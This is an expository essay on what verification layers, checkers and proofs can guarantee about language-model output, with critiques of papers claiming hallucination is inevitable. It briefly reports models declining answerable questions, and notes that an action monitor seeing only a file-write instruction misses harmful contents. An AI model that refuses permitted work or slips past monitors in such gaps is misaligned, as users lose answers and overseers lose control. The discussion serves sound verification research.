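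*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) similarly argues that a language model combined with a compiler, type checker or proof kernel is still incomplete, and that the verifier may even supply the expressive power that makes undecidability possible. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that any output the verification layer releases is wrong. An incomplete system leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and the layer can abstain on those.

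### How checkers give up completeness

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces a program's exact values with a simpler description that covers all of them. Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 10, and a checker checks whether a program ever outputs 0. One simple method is to track only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. For a program that returns x² + 1, the checker finds that x² lies between 0 and 100, so the output lies between 1 and 101. It accepts the program because the output is never 0.

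For x² − x + 1, the method again puts x² between 0 and 100. It then subtracts a number between 0 and 10, which gives a range from −10 to 100, and adds 1, which gives −9 to 101. This range includes 0, so the checker must abstain. The program never outputs 0, because x² is never smaller than x for a whole number. The false alarm arises because the method treats x² and x as if they could vary independently. Getting a quick answer means tolerating such false alarms. The method is still sound because its range includes every value that can occur, even if it also includes some that cannot. The Busy Beaver deciders worked in the same way, with sets that could include configurations the machine never reached.

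George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, leaves the hard work of proving a program safe to whoever supplies it. The recipient, such as an operating system that has to run code from strangers, publishes a safety rule, and the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's own software works out from the program exactly what the proof must establish, then checks that the proof establishes it. If an attacker alters the program, the recipient rejects it unless the proof still holds, in which case the altered program also obeys the rule.

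The supplier can also certify that a loop terminates by naming a non-negative whole number that decreases on each pass. For the rejected loop above, that number is n, and the checker only has to confirm that n decreases both when it is even and when it is odd. This replaces an undecidable question, whether the program stops, with a decidable one, whether the attached argument is a valid proof that it stops. The layer must still abstain when a program stops but nobody can supply the proof.

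A verification layer that requires proof certificates can exclude many programs that a language model judges correctly. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested frontier models on the termination tasks of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. The models were almost as good as specialized analysers at predicting whether a program terminates, but they were much worse at constructing valid proofs, and their performance dropped on longer programs. Models have improved since these tests, but the layer still can't accept a correct prediction without a proof.

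Another approach is to have the model write in a language that excludes the error. Bernardi and colleagues note that in Rocq, recursion, in which a function calls itself, must follow a fixed pattern that guarantees termination. Each call must work on a smaller part of the original input. For example, a function on lists may call itself on the list without its first item, and since the list is finite, the calls must end. Bernardi and colleagues also cite work showing that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers.

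Type systems, the rules by which many programming languages reject nonsensical operations such as dividing a number by a word, make the same tradeoff. Bernardi and colleagues note that common type systems reject a harmless function that applies its argument to itself, but that this limitation does not make type systems less useful in practice. A restriction helps only if it limits what programs can do. Amer and colleagues point out that a rule about format alone leaves the problem as hard as before.

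A checker can also be complete within a bounded domain. If a program takes one 16-bit number, it has 65,536 possible inputs, and a checker can run it on each for up to 1,000 steps. That takes at most about 66 million steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to try. Amer and colleagues note that limiting the length of a model's output makes the set of forbidden outputs finite, so a perfect checker exists for any given limit. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can construct that checker for every limit.

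In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) ranks verifiers from 0 to 5. The top three levels are for completeness, by which Yin means an assurance that the system has missed nothing. For example, substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is another, while a procedure that solves all quadratic equations finds both. Level 3 is completeness for a single property, level 4 is for a restricted domain, and level 5 is for every property, which Yin says is impossible.

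A verification layer can sometimes avoid predicting behaviour. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that watches a running program and stops it just before any action on a list of harmful ones. No checker can decide from the text of every program whether it will ever take such an action, but the monitor blocks every such action and stops only programs that attempt one. This works only if the monitor can see and block every action and someone can list the harmful ones. For example, a monitor that sees only the instruction to write a file will not detect harm in the file's contents.

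### When humans can prove what the system cannot

The theorem that every checker must reject some good programs does not identify any of them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show how to build one that a human can easily judge. Their theorem uses three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it answers each question correctly or abstains.
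- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted by people and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Their result applies to any program, including language models and formal checkers, whether or not it gives reasons for its answers.

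Let A be a system that examines programs and answers "well-behaved" if a program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and involves no chance. The proof uses this program:

```
goedel_program():
    if A(goedel_program) is "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A returned "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never returns that answer, so the program returns 0 and stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude from this argument that the program is well-behaved, but A cannot return that answer without being wrong.

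The simple version fails if A might run forever, because then `goedel_program` might too. It also doesn't cover systems that answer at random. The full version of Panigrahy and Sharan avoids both problems by checking a finite record of a run of A instead of running A itself. In slightly simplified form, it is:

```
goedel_program(P, T):
    if T is a valid record of A examining P,
       and T ends with the answer "well-behaved",
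       and (P, T) is a valid input for P:
        return "Not" followed by the output of P(P, T)
    else:
        return 0
```

If A is accurate, this program always stops. Checking the record takes finite time, and the program runs P only if A has found P to be well-behaved, in which case P stops. Suppose some record T shows A calling `goedel_program` itself well-behaved. When `goedel_program` receives its own text and this T as input, its output must be "Not" followed by that same output. No finite text satisfies this, so the program never stops on this input and A's answer was wrong. An accurate A therefore has no such record. Because the record includes any random choices, an accurate A cannot call `goedel_program` well-behaved with even a tiny probability.

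The argument assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, humans can prove only "if A is accurate, `goedel_program` is well-behaved", and A may be able to prove this too. Panigrahy and Sharan let people trust A for any reason, including a good record in tests. But A could have a flaw that the tests missed. If that flaw leads A to classify `goedel_program` as well-behaved, the people who trusted A are wrong too. Tests can therefore give humans strong evidence that the program is well-behaved, but no unconditional proof.

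We don't need the assumption if the checker has been proved sound, as the termination checker above has. Suppose a program runs this checker on its own text, loops forever if the checker accepts, and stops otherwise. The text contains a loop with no counter, so the checker rejects it and the program stops. Because we have proved the checker sound, we know that the program stops, which this checker can't establish. A slightly better checker could accept this program.

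The result doesn't show that humans reason better than machines. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop and then does the opposite of what she says. Alice can't correctly answer that it will stop, but Bob can if he knows that Alice never makes mistakes and that she will decline to answer. A second computer system that trusts system A could likewise judge the program that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their theorem from the claim by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorems show human minds can do what no machine can.

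Adding "A is accurate" as an axiom creates a new system, B, that has the humans' extra knowledge. If A is accurate and B's other reasoning is sound, B can correctly judge the program built for A. But B has its own blind spot, because the same construction yields a program for B, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out. Adding "B is accurate" creates a third system with the same problem, and so on without end.

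A system that takes its own accuracy as an axiom can derive from it that the program built for that system is well-behaved. If the system gives this answer, the program loops forever, so the answer is false and the system is inaccurate. Similarly, Gödel's second theorem implies that a formal theory with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but it doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether a program stops within T steps, which can always be settled by running it that long. They construct a program that runs A on this question about itself, halts if A answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. If A answered "no" well before the limit, the program would halt in time and make the answer false. An accurate A must therefore use almost all of the T steps or abstain. If T is 10^18 and a computer takes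 a billion steps per second, A would need almost 32 years to answer. Yet someone who trusts A can give a short proof that the program won't stop in time.

Under mild conditions on A, Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other behavioural properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Allowing A some error doesn't remove the limit. Suppose A always finishes and its probability estimates need only be within 0.25 of the truth. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but on which A must always abstain.

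These are worst cases, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, and a system that fails on them may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The programs in the proofs all call the system that is evaluating them. Ordinary software rarely does this, but Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that it could become more plausible as systems take on general-purpose tasks.

### Designing outputs so that they can be verified

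Omohundro has answered the halting-problem objection by arguing that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify general software. *Design, Implement and Verify*, an online discussion of whether one could test an AI for friendliness, makes a similar point. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent programmers from writing useful software, because they work out why a program does what they want as they write it, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and asking whether it works.

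A language model can work this way too. If the checker accepts only counting loops, the layer can prompt the model to write them. Rejecting a program matters little if the model can write an acceptable one that does the same job, as with the loop that always ended at 1. Amer and colleagues write that a guarantee might require only that some output serving each need get through, and that their theorem doesn't show such a guarantee to be impossible.

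One reply is that some useful outputs have no verifiable version. This can be proved for termination. Suppose that every program in a programming language stops, and that its programs can do basic arithmetic and reuse an input. An interpreter for the language takes the text of any program in it, along with an input, and runs the program on that input. This interpreter always stops, because every program it runs does, but it can't be written in the language itself. If it could, the language would also contain a program that runs any given text on itself and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number 1 greater than the number it returns, which is impossible.

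Adding a step limit gets around this. An interpreter limited to a billion steps needs only a counting loop, as does a Collatz program limited to a million, so even the simple checker above can confirm that both always stop. But the interpreter may stop before it finishes running the program it was given, and the Collatz program may stop before it reaches 1. Proof that they stop therefore doesn't guarantee the result the user wanted.

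Other useful properties are hard to state at all. A programmer can specify that a program never writes outside its own memory, and prove it with well-developed methods. It is much harder to specify that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a database on somebody else's server. A proof would need an accurate model of that server, including the bug. Omohundro's answer works best where engineers control the whole system and can describe it precisely, and is much weaker for programs that must deal with software, people or physical surroundings that nobody has modelled.

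Abstention isn't automatically the safe choice, because a verification layer can also reject output that would have improved safety. Amer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a security tool that blocks an unfamiliar technique needed to recognize a weakness.

How often this matters depends on what people ask for. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed probability distribution over outputs, there are sound checkers that block permitted outputs with arbitrarily low probability. Such a checker uses a finite list of outputs that account for almost all the probability. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. Undecidability therefore sets no minimum on how often a layer must abstain in ordinary use. However, if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can build such a checker for every finite list, because it would have to determine which outputs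 are permitted. Developers have to measure how often their own checker abstains with their model and users.

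## What do the proofs that hallucination is inevitable show?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design, its training data or the wording of the prompt. Many people have taken this to mean that nobody can ever eliminate hallucinations. The proof is correct, and it uses the same kind of argument as Turing's proof about the halting problem. But its definition of hallucination is so broad that an honest refusal can count as one, as can answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France.

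### A truth built to defeat the models

Xu and colleagues define the ground truth as a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible prompt. They treat a language model h as a program that always finishes and returns one output for each prompt. Training changes the program, so they write h[i] for the model after i training examples, each a prompt paired with its correct output.

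**A model h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is some prompt s for which h[i](s) differs from f(s).**

To escape this verdict, a model must at some stage of its training answer every possible prompt exactly as f does.

Theorem 1 covers any list of models that a program can generate, including infinite lists. For every such list, there is a computable function f (one that a program can calculate) such that every model on the list hallucinates when judged against f. Theorem 2 adds that f can be chosen so that each model, at each stage of training, errs on infinitely many prompts. Theorem 3 applies both results to a list of one model, so for every computable model there is some f against which it errs on infinitely many prompts.

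The proof of Theorem 1 lists the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and lists the prompts. It then chooses f to disagree with the first model on the first prompt, with the second model on the second prompt, and so on. With three models and three prompts, the table might look like this:

| | Capital of France? | 2 + 2? | Is 91 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Paris** | 4 | yes |
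| Model B | Paris | **4** | no |
| Model C | Lyon | 5 | **no** |
| f | Lyon | 5 | yes |

Model A answers "Paris" to the first prompt, so f must give something else, such as "Lyon". Model B answers "4" to the second, so f gives "5". Model C answers "no" to the third, so f gives "yes". The construction continues down the diagonal, so every model on the list disagrees with f at least once. Model C agrees with f about France and about 2 + 2, so the only one of its three answers that counts as a hallucination is that 91 isn't prime, which is true.

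To get infinitely many errors, f must differ on each prompt from every model reached so far. On the second prompt it must differ from both A and B, so "5" still works. On the third it must differ from all three models, whose answers include both "yes" and "no", so f must give another answer, such as "sometimes". If this continues, A is wrong on every prompt, B on every prompt from the second onwards, and C on every prompt from the third onwards.

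### From the formal world to real systems

The table shows that f is built after the models are listed. For every model there is an f on which it hallucinates, but it doesn't follow that there is one particular f, such as arithmetic or geography, on which every model hallucinates. Every computable f has a program that calculates it. That program is a language model by Xu and colleagues' definition, and it never hallucinates with respect to f, but it isn't on the list from which f was built.

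Xu and colleagues correctly prove that no single training procedure would eventually learn every computable f from examples. They then argue that because the formal world is part of the real one, nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either. This step needs the further premise that somebody will require the model to match an f chosen to defeat it.

A single question can force a wrong answer from every model that has to answer "yes" or "no". Suppose a user asks, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If the model answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer wasn't "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". A model that may decline to answer doesn't have to give a false answer.

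Under this definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f itself gives that answer for the prompt. Xu and colleagues note in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The factorizing layer described earlier shows how weak this conclusion is. It can factor 91 as 7 × 13 whether or not 91 appeared in any training data, and this answer is wrong only in formal worlds where multiplication is defined differently.

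The theorem also covers a model joined to a verification layer. If the layer limits the number of attempts and the time for each, the pair is a program that always finishes, so it fails to match some f. Suppose the layer releases only correct prime factorizations, with the factors in ascending order. If f is correct factorization in that form, the pair can differ from f only by abstaining. If f is any other function, the pair differs from it, but computing that f isn't the pair's task. In general, the theorem shows that the pair sometimes abstains or errs, but doesn't show which.

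Xu and colleagues draw a narrower practical conclusion than their title suggests. They write that models "trained only with input-output pairs will hallucinate when used as general problem solvers", and that nobody should use them automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. They think programmed guardrails may be effective. They also write that Theorem 3 doesn't apply to models that use databases, calculators or logical reasoning tools, because these supply information about f that the training examples don't. A model with a fixed set of tools is still one program, so it will hallucinate on some other f. But the proof chooses f after the model is fixed, so it doesn't show that the model must fail on an f its tools already encode. Xu and colleagues leave open how well any of these aids will scale to real tasks.

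Their paper also lists tasks where f is an ordinary problem rather than one built to make models fail. Current models run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and some problems need more steps than that. There are 2^n strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, so listing them all produces 8 strings for n = 3 and more than 10^15 for n = 50. Presburger's arithmetic without multiplication is decidable, but any algorithm for it needs a number of steps that grows as an exponential of an exponential. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, polynomial-time models also cannot solve satisfiability in general, which is the question of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

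These examples are better evidence about real models than the diagonal construction, but they don't rule out a restricted guarantee. For example, a layer can check the values the model proposes for a formula and report the formula as satisfiable only if they satisfy it. Such a layer is never wrong, though it will often abstain on large formulas.

### How often must a model err?

None of this gives an error rate. Infinitely many prompts are longer than a million pages, and a model could fail on all of them without any user noticing. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result about error rates in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). With two colleagues, they extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to cover prompts and answers such as "I don't know".

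A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training data contain no errors. The model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

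The reason goes back to Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is approximately the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source will concern people who do not appear in that text. A calibrated model imitates its source, so it gives dates for such people about as often as the source does. Each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

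The 2025 version makes this exact. Let s be the share of facts that appear once, N the number of training examples and δ a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, where each question has 364 wrong answers, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

**error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

With s = 20 per cent, N = 10 million and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 15.3 per cent. With N = 1 billion, it is at least 18.9 per cent. The bound can't be much higher, because the paper also gives an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model. With the same probability, that model's error rate would be at most 20.4 per cent when N = 10 million.

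This inequality follows from a more general one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. We can use the model to classify statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Let m be the share of statements it misclassifies in a mixture that is half valid training text and half random errors.

**error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the judge accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts. The proof adds up two kinds of error:

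- Suppose the judge accepts a fraction a of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces them with a total probability of at least a.
- Suppose the judge rejects a fraction b of the training text. Then it also rejects at least b − δ of the model's own output. Valid statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of this rejected output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

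Together these give a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, and a + b equals 2m because the mixture was half and half. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, or 0.003. If the judge misclassifies 10 per cent of the mixture and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 18.7 per cent.

The inequality also limits how well calibrated an error-free model can be. If the error rate is zero and m is still 10 per cent, δ must be at least 0.197, so the model is badly calibrated in this sense. This need not matter to its users. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers the questions in the database, works out well-formed sums and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its output contains far more admissions of ignorance than ordinary text does. The paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable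 only for base models, which have been trained to imitate text and have had no further training.

Standard training keeps δ small. If δ weren't zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together could reduce the training loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits this account.

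Further training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper are graded this way. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95 per cent sure would average 0.5 points and should answer.

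This would reduce errors but not guarantee their absence, because a model can be 95 per cent sure and wrong. A model can also abstain too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an abstention mechanism on three older OpenAI models with a set of 50 questions. Between 0 and 4 per cent of the responses were hallucinations, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered.

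The statistical bounds apply only to the model itself. They do not apply to a layer that releases a birthday only if it matches an entry in a civil register, however well or badly calibrated the model is. The layer abstains when the register has no entry, and it repeats the register's mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also cites related theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. The theorem in *Flood and Harvest* about generating mathematics shows that access to a perfect verifier changes this tradeoff.

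### Making errors rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the theorem of Xu and colleagues. They prove that there is a single ground truth against which every computable model errs on infinitely many prompts. This is possible because no program can compute that ground truth.

They also let a prompt have several acceptable outputs, so an unprovable sentence doesn't have to lead to a false answer, contrary to one common appeal to Gödel. For example, the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can still answer correctly by saying that the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

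Their main argument is that an infinite set of prompts can have a very small probability. Number the prompts from 0 and suppose that prompt i has probability (1/2)^(i+1). A model that errs on every prompt from number 20 onwards errs on infinitely many, but their total probability is (1/2)^20, less than one in a million. The models in the table for Theorem 2 also fail this way, and a model further down the list can get more prompts right before its errors begin.

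Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training method, given enough data, makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth and the distribution of prompts. They assume that the training examples are independent, come from the same distribution as the later prompts and contain only acceptable answers.

The method stores the training examples in a table. If a prompt is in the table, the method returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. With enough examples, the table contains nearly every prompt that is at all likely to come up, but the number needed is enormous. Suppose prompts use 27 characters (the letters and a space) and 99.6 per cent of them are at most ten characters long. By the formula of Suzuki and colleagues, being 99 per cent sure of a hallucination rate below 1 per cent would take about 5.7 × 10^19 examples.

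Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the number is huge, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language. They aim to show that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is the cause, not the diagonal argument. They don't recommend memorization. The theorem supports their conclusion but doesn't suggest how to build a better model.

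Its definition of hallucination again includes refusals. Every stored answer is acceptable, so the memorizing program can hallucinate only by returning an empty string. If we count the empty string as abstention, the program makes no errors even after a single training example, and the extra 10^19 examples improve only its coverage.

Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether rare errors are negligible depends on the use. They compare ignoring such errors to data compression, where Claude Shannon's source coding theorem allows engineers to ignore messages of very low total probability. But a service that answers a billion prompts a day with an error rate of one in a million still makes about 1,000 errors a day. The comparison also fails if an attacker chooses the prompts, because the attacker can pick those that are rare in ordinary use. A restricted guarantee still holds in that case because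 it covers every request.

### Arguments from the halting problem

In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) use the halting problem as the ground truth. The model takes a program as input and assigns a probability to each of two verdicts, "halts" and "doesn't halt". Roughly, it hallucinates if it assigns the correct verdict a probability below one half.

Under this definition, every model hallucinates on infinitely many programs. If it hallucinated on only finitely many, a programmer could list those exceptions and so solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues gave the same argument for imperfect checkers.

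This proof works, but it counts abstentions as hallucinations, because a model that puts most of its probability on "unknown" gives the correct verdict a low probability. If abstentions don't count as hallucinations, the theorem is that every model errs or abstains on infinitely many programs, and a layer can satisfy it by abstaining rather than erring.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give nearly the same proof for models that must always output 0 or 1. The proof shows that a model must make errors somewhere among infinitely many forced answers, but not that any particular answer is wrong. For example, a model that answers that the program "return 1" halts is right. So it doesn't follow that, with such questions, "attempting an answer inevitably leads to hallucination", as they write.

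Mohsin and colleagues also restate Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues, but their proof contains a small error. To make each model fail infinitely often, they define the correct answer to prompt k to differ from the answer of model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. This remainder is always k, so each model is used only once and is guaranteed to fail only once. The theorem is still true, because the original construction makes the correct answer to each prompt differ from the answers of all the models reached so far.

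Both papers include another argument that doesn't depend on undecidability. A model of finite size can hold only a finite amount of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. There are more possible files of 2 × 10^13 random bits than possible settings of those parameters, so for most such files, no setting can give the correct answer to every question of the form "What is bit number i?" The model must get some wrong or abstain. This limit affects ordinary requests, such as quoting a particular page of a novel word for word, but a model with access to the file can look up the answer.

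Shi and colleagues describe retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents before answering, as an oracle, and claim that it provides an "absolute escape" from hallucination. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some kind in one step, even if no program could. A model with an oracle for the halting problem would answer all halting questions correctly. But a collection of documents is finite, and searching it is an ordinary computation. The documents may record that particular programs halt, but searching them can't settle the question for every program.

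Their proof takes a model's answer to some prompt and defines the oracle's reply as "the answer is not" followed by that answer. A second model that can consult the oracle copies this reply and is correct by definition. The proof shows that a system with access to the answers can give them, but it gives no reason to think that a real document collection contains them.

### Arguments from undecidable intent and from Gödel

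In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucination research, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can always understand what a user means. They suppose that a program T classifies every user's intent perfectly, so that a second program can decide whether T has classified any given input correctly. From this they construct a supposed algorithm for the acceptance problem, which is to decide whether a given program accepts a given input. This problem is closely related to the halting problem and is also undecidable, so they conclude that T can't exist.

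Li and colleagues' reduction is missing a step. It needs to turn M and w into a message whose intent depends on whether M accepts w, just as the proof of Rice's theorem turned the program p into the program q. Without that step, their algorithm reports only whether T has understood a message, which gives no information about M.

If we repair the argument by having the user ask whether M accepts w, the intent is clear and only the answer is hard to find, so we are back to the halting argument. The argument therefore doesn't show that understanding people perfectly is impossible, though it may well be, since requests are often ambiguous.

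Li and colleagues also apply Gödel's first theorem directly to language models. They argue that because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't be both complete and consistent, a model will always generate statements that nobody can verify, so factual hallucinations are unavoidable. But Gödel's theorem is about theories with axioms and rules of proof, and a language model has neither. Even a system built on such a theory, like Aristotle, doesn't have to assert sentences that the theory leaves undecided, and Lean has checked the sentences it does assert.

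Their use of the second theorem fails in a similar way. They argue that a model can't prove its own consistency and so can't avoid contradicting itself. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency either, but it contains no contradiction, as set theory proves. Li and colleagues are right that writing one token at a time can produce contradictions, but a checker that reads the finished output can catch any that its specification covers.

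They also use the halting problem to argue that a model can't know when to stop writing and might go on forever. In practice, developers set a maximum number of tokens, so the program always stops. The reply may break off mid-sentence, but the layer can reject it.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes another argument of this type. In it, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use incompleteness to argue that a model can't verify its own answers because its training data are incomplete. The word "incomplete" has two meanings here. Training data are incomplete if they leave out facts, and adding a missing fact fills that gap. Gödel's kind of incompleteness remains after each new axiom is added, as the example of the program M showed.

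Karpowicz's own impossibility theorems don't rely on Gödel. He discusses parallels with Gödel's work, but describes them as speculation and as neither premises nor consequences of his results. He models a language model as an auction in which its components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the answer. He asks for four properties:

- the components report their knowledge truthfully;
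- the combined answer has no more confidence than they supplied;
- every relevant component takes part;
- the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

When the components all contain the same relevant fact and compete to assert it, no method of combining their reports has all four properties.

Karpowicz also derives versions for components that report probabilities and for the transformer, the standard design of language models. A simplified example shows how a transformer can become overconfident. Suppose two components each favour "yes" over "no" by 4 to 1 (80 per cent). A transformer adds their scores, which multiplies the odds, so the combined answer favours "yes" by 16 to 1 (about 94 per cent). This would be justified if the components relied on independent evidence, but if both relied on the same evidence, the answer should have stayed at 80 per cent.

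The answer "yes" may still be correct. Karpowicz defines hallucination as this kind of excess confidence and notes that his theorems don't prove that any output is false. The theorems also rely on specific conditions and on how one divides the model into components, so they don't show that every answer must go wrong.

Karpowicz ends with a positive result that is useful for a verification layer. Nothing inside a model can certify, in the worst case, that its answer is true. But if someone outside the model decides which documents count as evidence, a checker can compare the answer with what those documents imply, and Karpowicz proves conditions under which a program can do this check. Such a layer could guarantee that it releases only claims the documents support. Those claims can still be false if the documents are wrong or out of date. For example, a layer that relies on last year's railway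 timetable would release some departure times that have since changed.

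## Which errors can be made impossible while the text is being generated?

A layer that compares an answer with a register or a timetable can run only after the answer is written. Errors of form, such as a missing bracket or a month numbered 14, are easier to prevent, because a program can block tokens that would cause them while the model is still generating text. This is called constrained decoding. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next.

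### Masking one token at a time

Suppose a user asks in which month the Titanic sank, and the software that will use the answer expects JSON, a standard text format for exchanging data between programs. A schema states which fields and values the JSON may contain. This one accepts only `{"month":N}`, without spaces, where N is a whole number from 1 to 12. Constrained decoding then works like this:

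```
text = ""
repeat:
    get the model's probability for every possible next token
    for every token t except the end marker:
        if no valid string begins with text + t:
            set the probability of t to 0
    if text is not yet a valid string:
        set the probability of the end marker to 0
    divide all the probabilities by their sum
    pick a token at random with these probabilities
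    if it is the end marker: return text
    otherwise add it to text
```

Setting probabilities to zero is called masking, and dividing by the sum, so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again, is called renormalizing. With invented probabilities, a run could go as follows:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and renormalizing |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.6, `{` 0.3, `April` 0.1 | `{` 1 |
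| `{` | `"month":` 1 | `"month":` 1 |
| `{"month":` | `"April"` 0.5, `4` 0.3, `5` 0.1, `14` 0.1 | `4` 0.75, `5` 0.25 |
| `{"month":4` or `{"month":5` | `}` 0.8, `,` 0.2 | `}` 1 |

After `{"month":`, the mask removes `"April"`, which is the right month in the wrong form, and `14`, which isn't a month. The tokens `4` and `5` had a total probability of 0.4, so dividing each one's probability by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The parser keeps a state that records how far through the schema the text has got, so it doesn't have to reread the text each time. Only the closing bracket can follow `4`, while `1` can be followed by the bracket, `0`, `1` or `2`.

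### The guarantee and its conditions

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and the schema above is a small example.

**If generation reaches the end marker, the output is a valid string of the grammar.**

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, prove this by induction. The empty text can be completed to a valid string. Every token that survives the mask leaves a text that can still be completed. The end marker survives only if the text is already valid. As with other restricted guarantees, the proof makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it does have conditions:

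- **The parser must look ahead correctly.** Suppose N also had to be a multiple of 7, so that only 7 was valid. A careless parser might accept `1`, since 10, 11 and 12 are all in range, and then find that neither 1 nor any of those is a multiple of 7. Generation would be stuck.
- **Some permitted token must have a probability above zero.** Vocabularies include all the common single characters, so the model can always spell out a valid continuation, though perhaps an unlikely one.
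- **Generation must finish.** A length limit can cut the text off at `{"month":1`, which isn't valid JSON. The layer can detect this and abstain.
- **The grammar must be the right one.** *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which models could either call tools, such as a search program, or answer in a fixed JSON schema. With both features switched on, the mask blocked the tokens that start a tool call. The models kept producing valid JSON but could no longer use their tools.

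The software that turns schemas into masks doesn't handle every schema used in practice. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) distinguishes schemas that a program accepts without an error, schemas for which its outputs are valid in tests, and schemas for which its mask permits exactly the valid outputs. Only the last kind has the full guarantee, and testing can't easily confirm that a schema belongs to it, because a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs.

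### Why the halting problem doesn't interfere

The month schema is a regular grammar, so a machine with a finite number of states can recognize its valid strings in one pass from left to right. To find out which states still allow a valid ending, a program marks the states where a string may end, then works backwards, marking every state that leads to a marked one. This always finishes because the number of states is finite. The mask then blocks any token that leads to an unmarked state.

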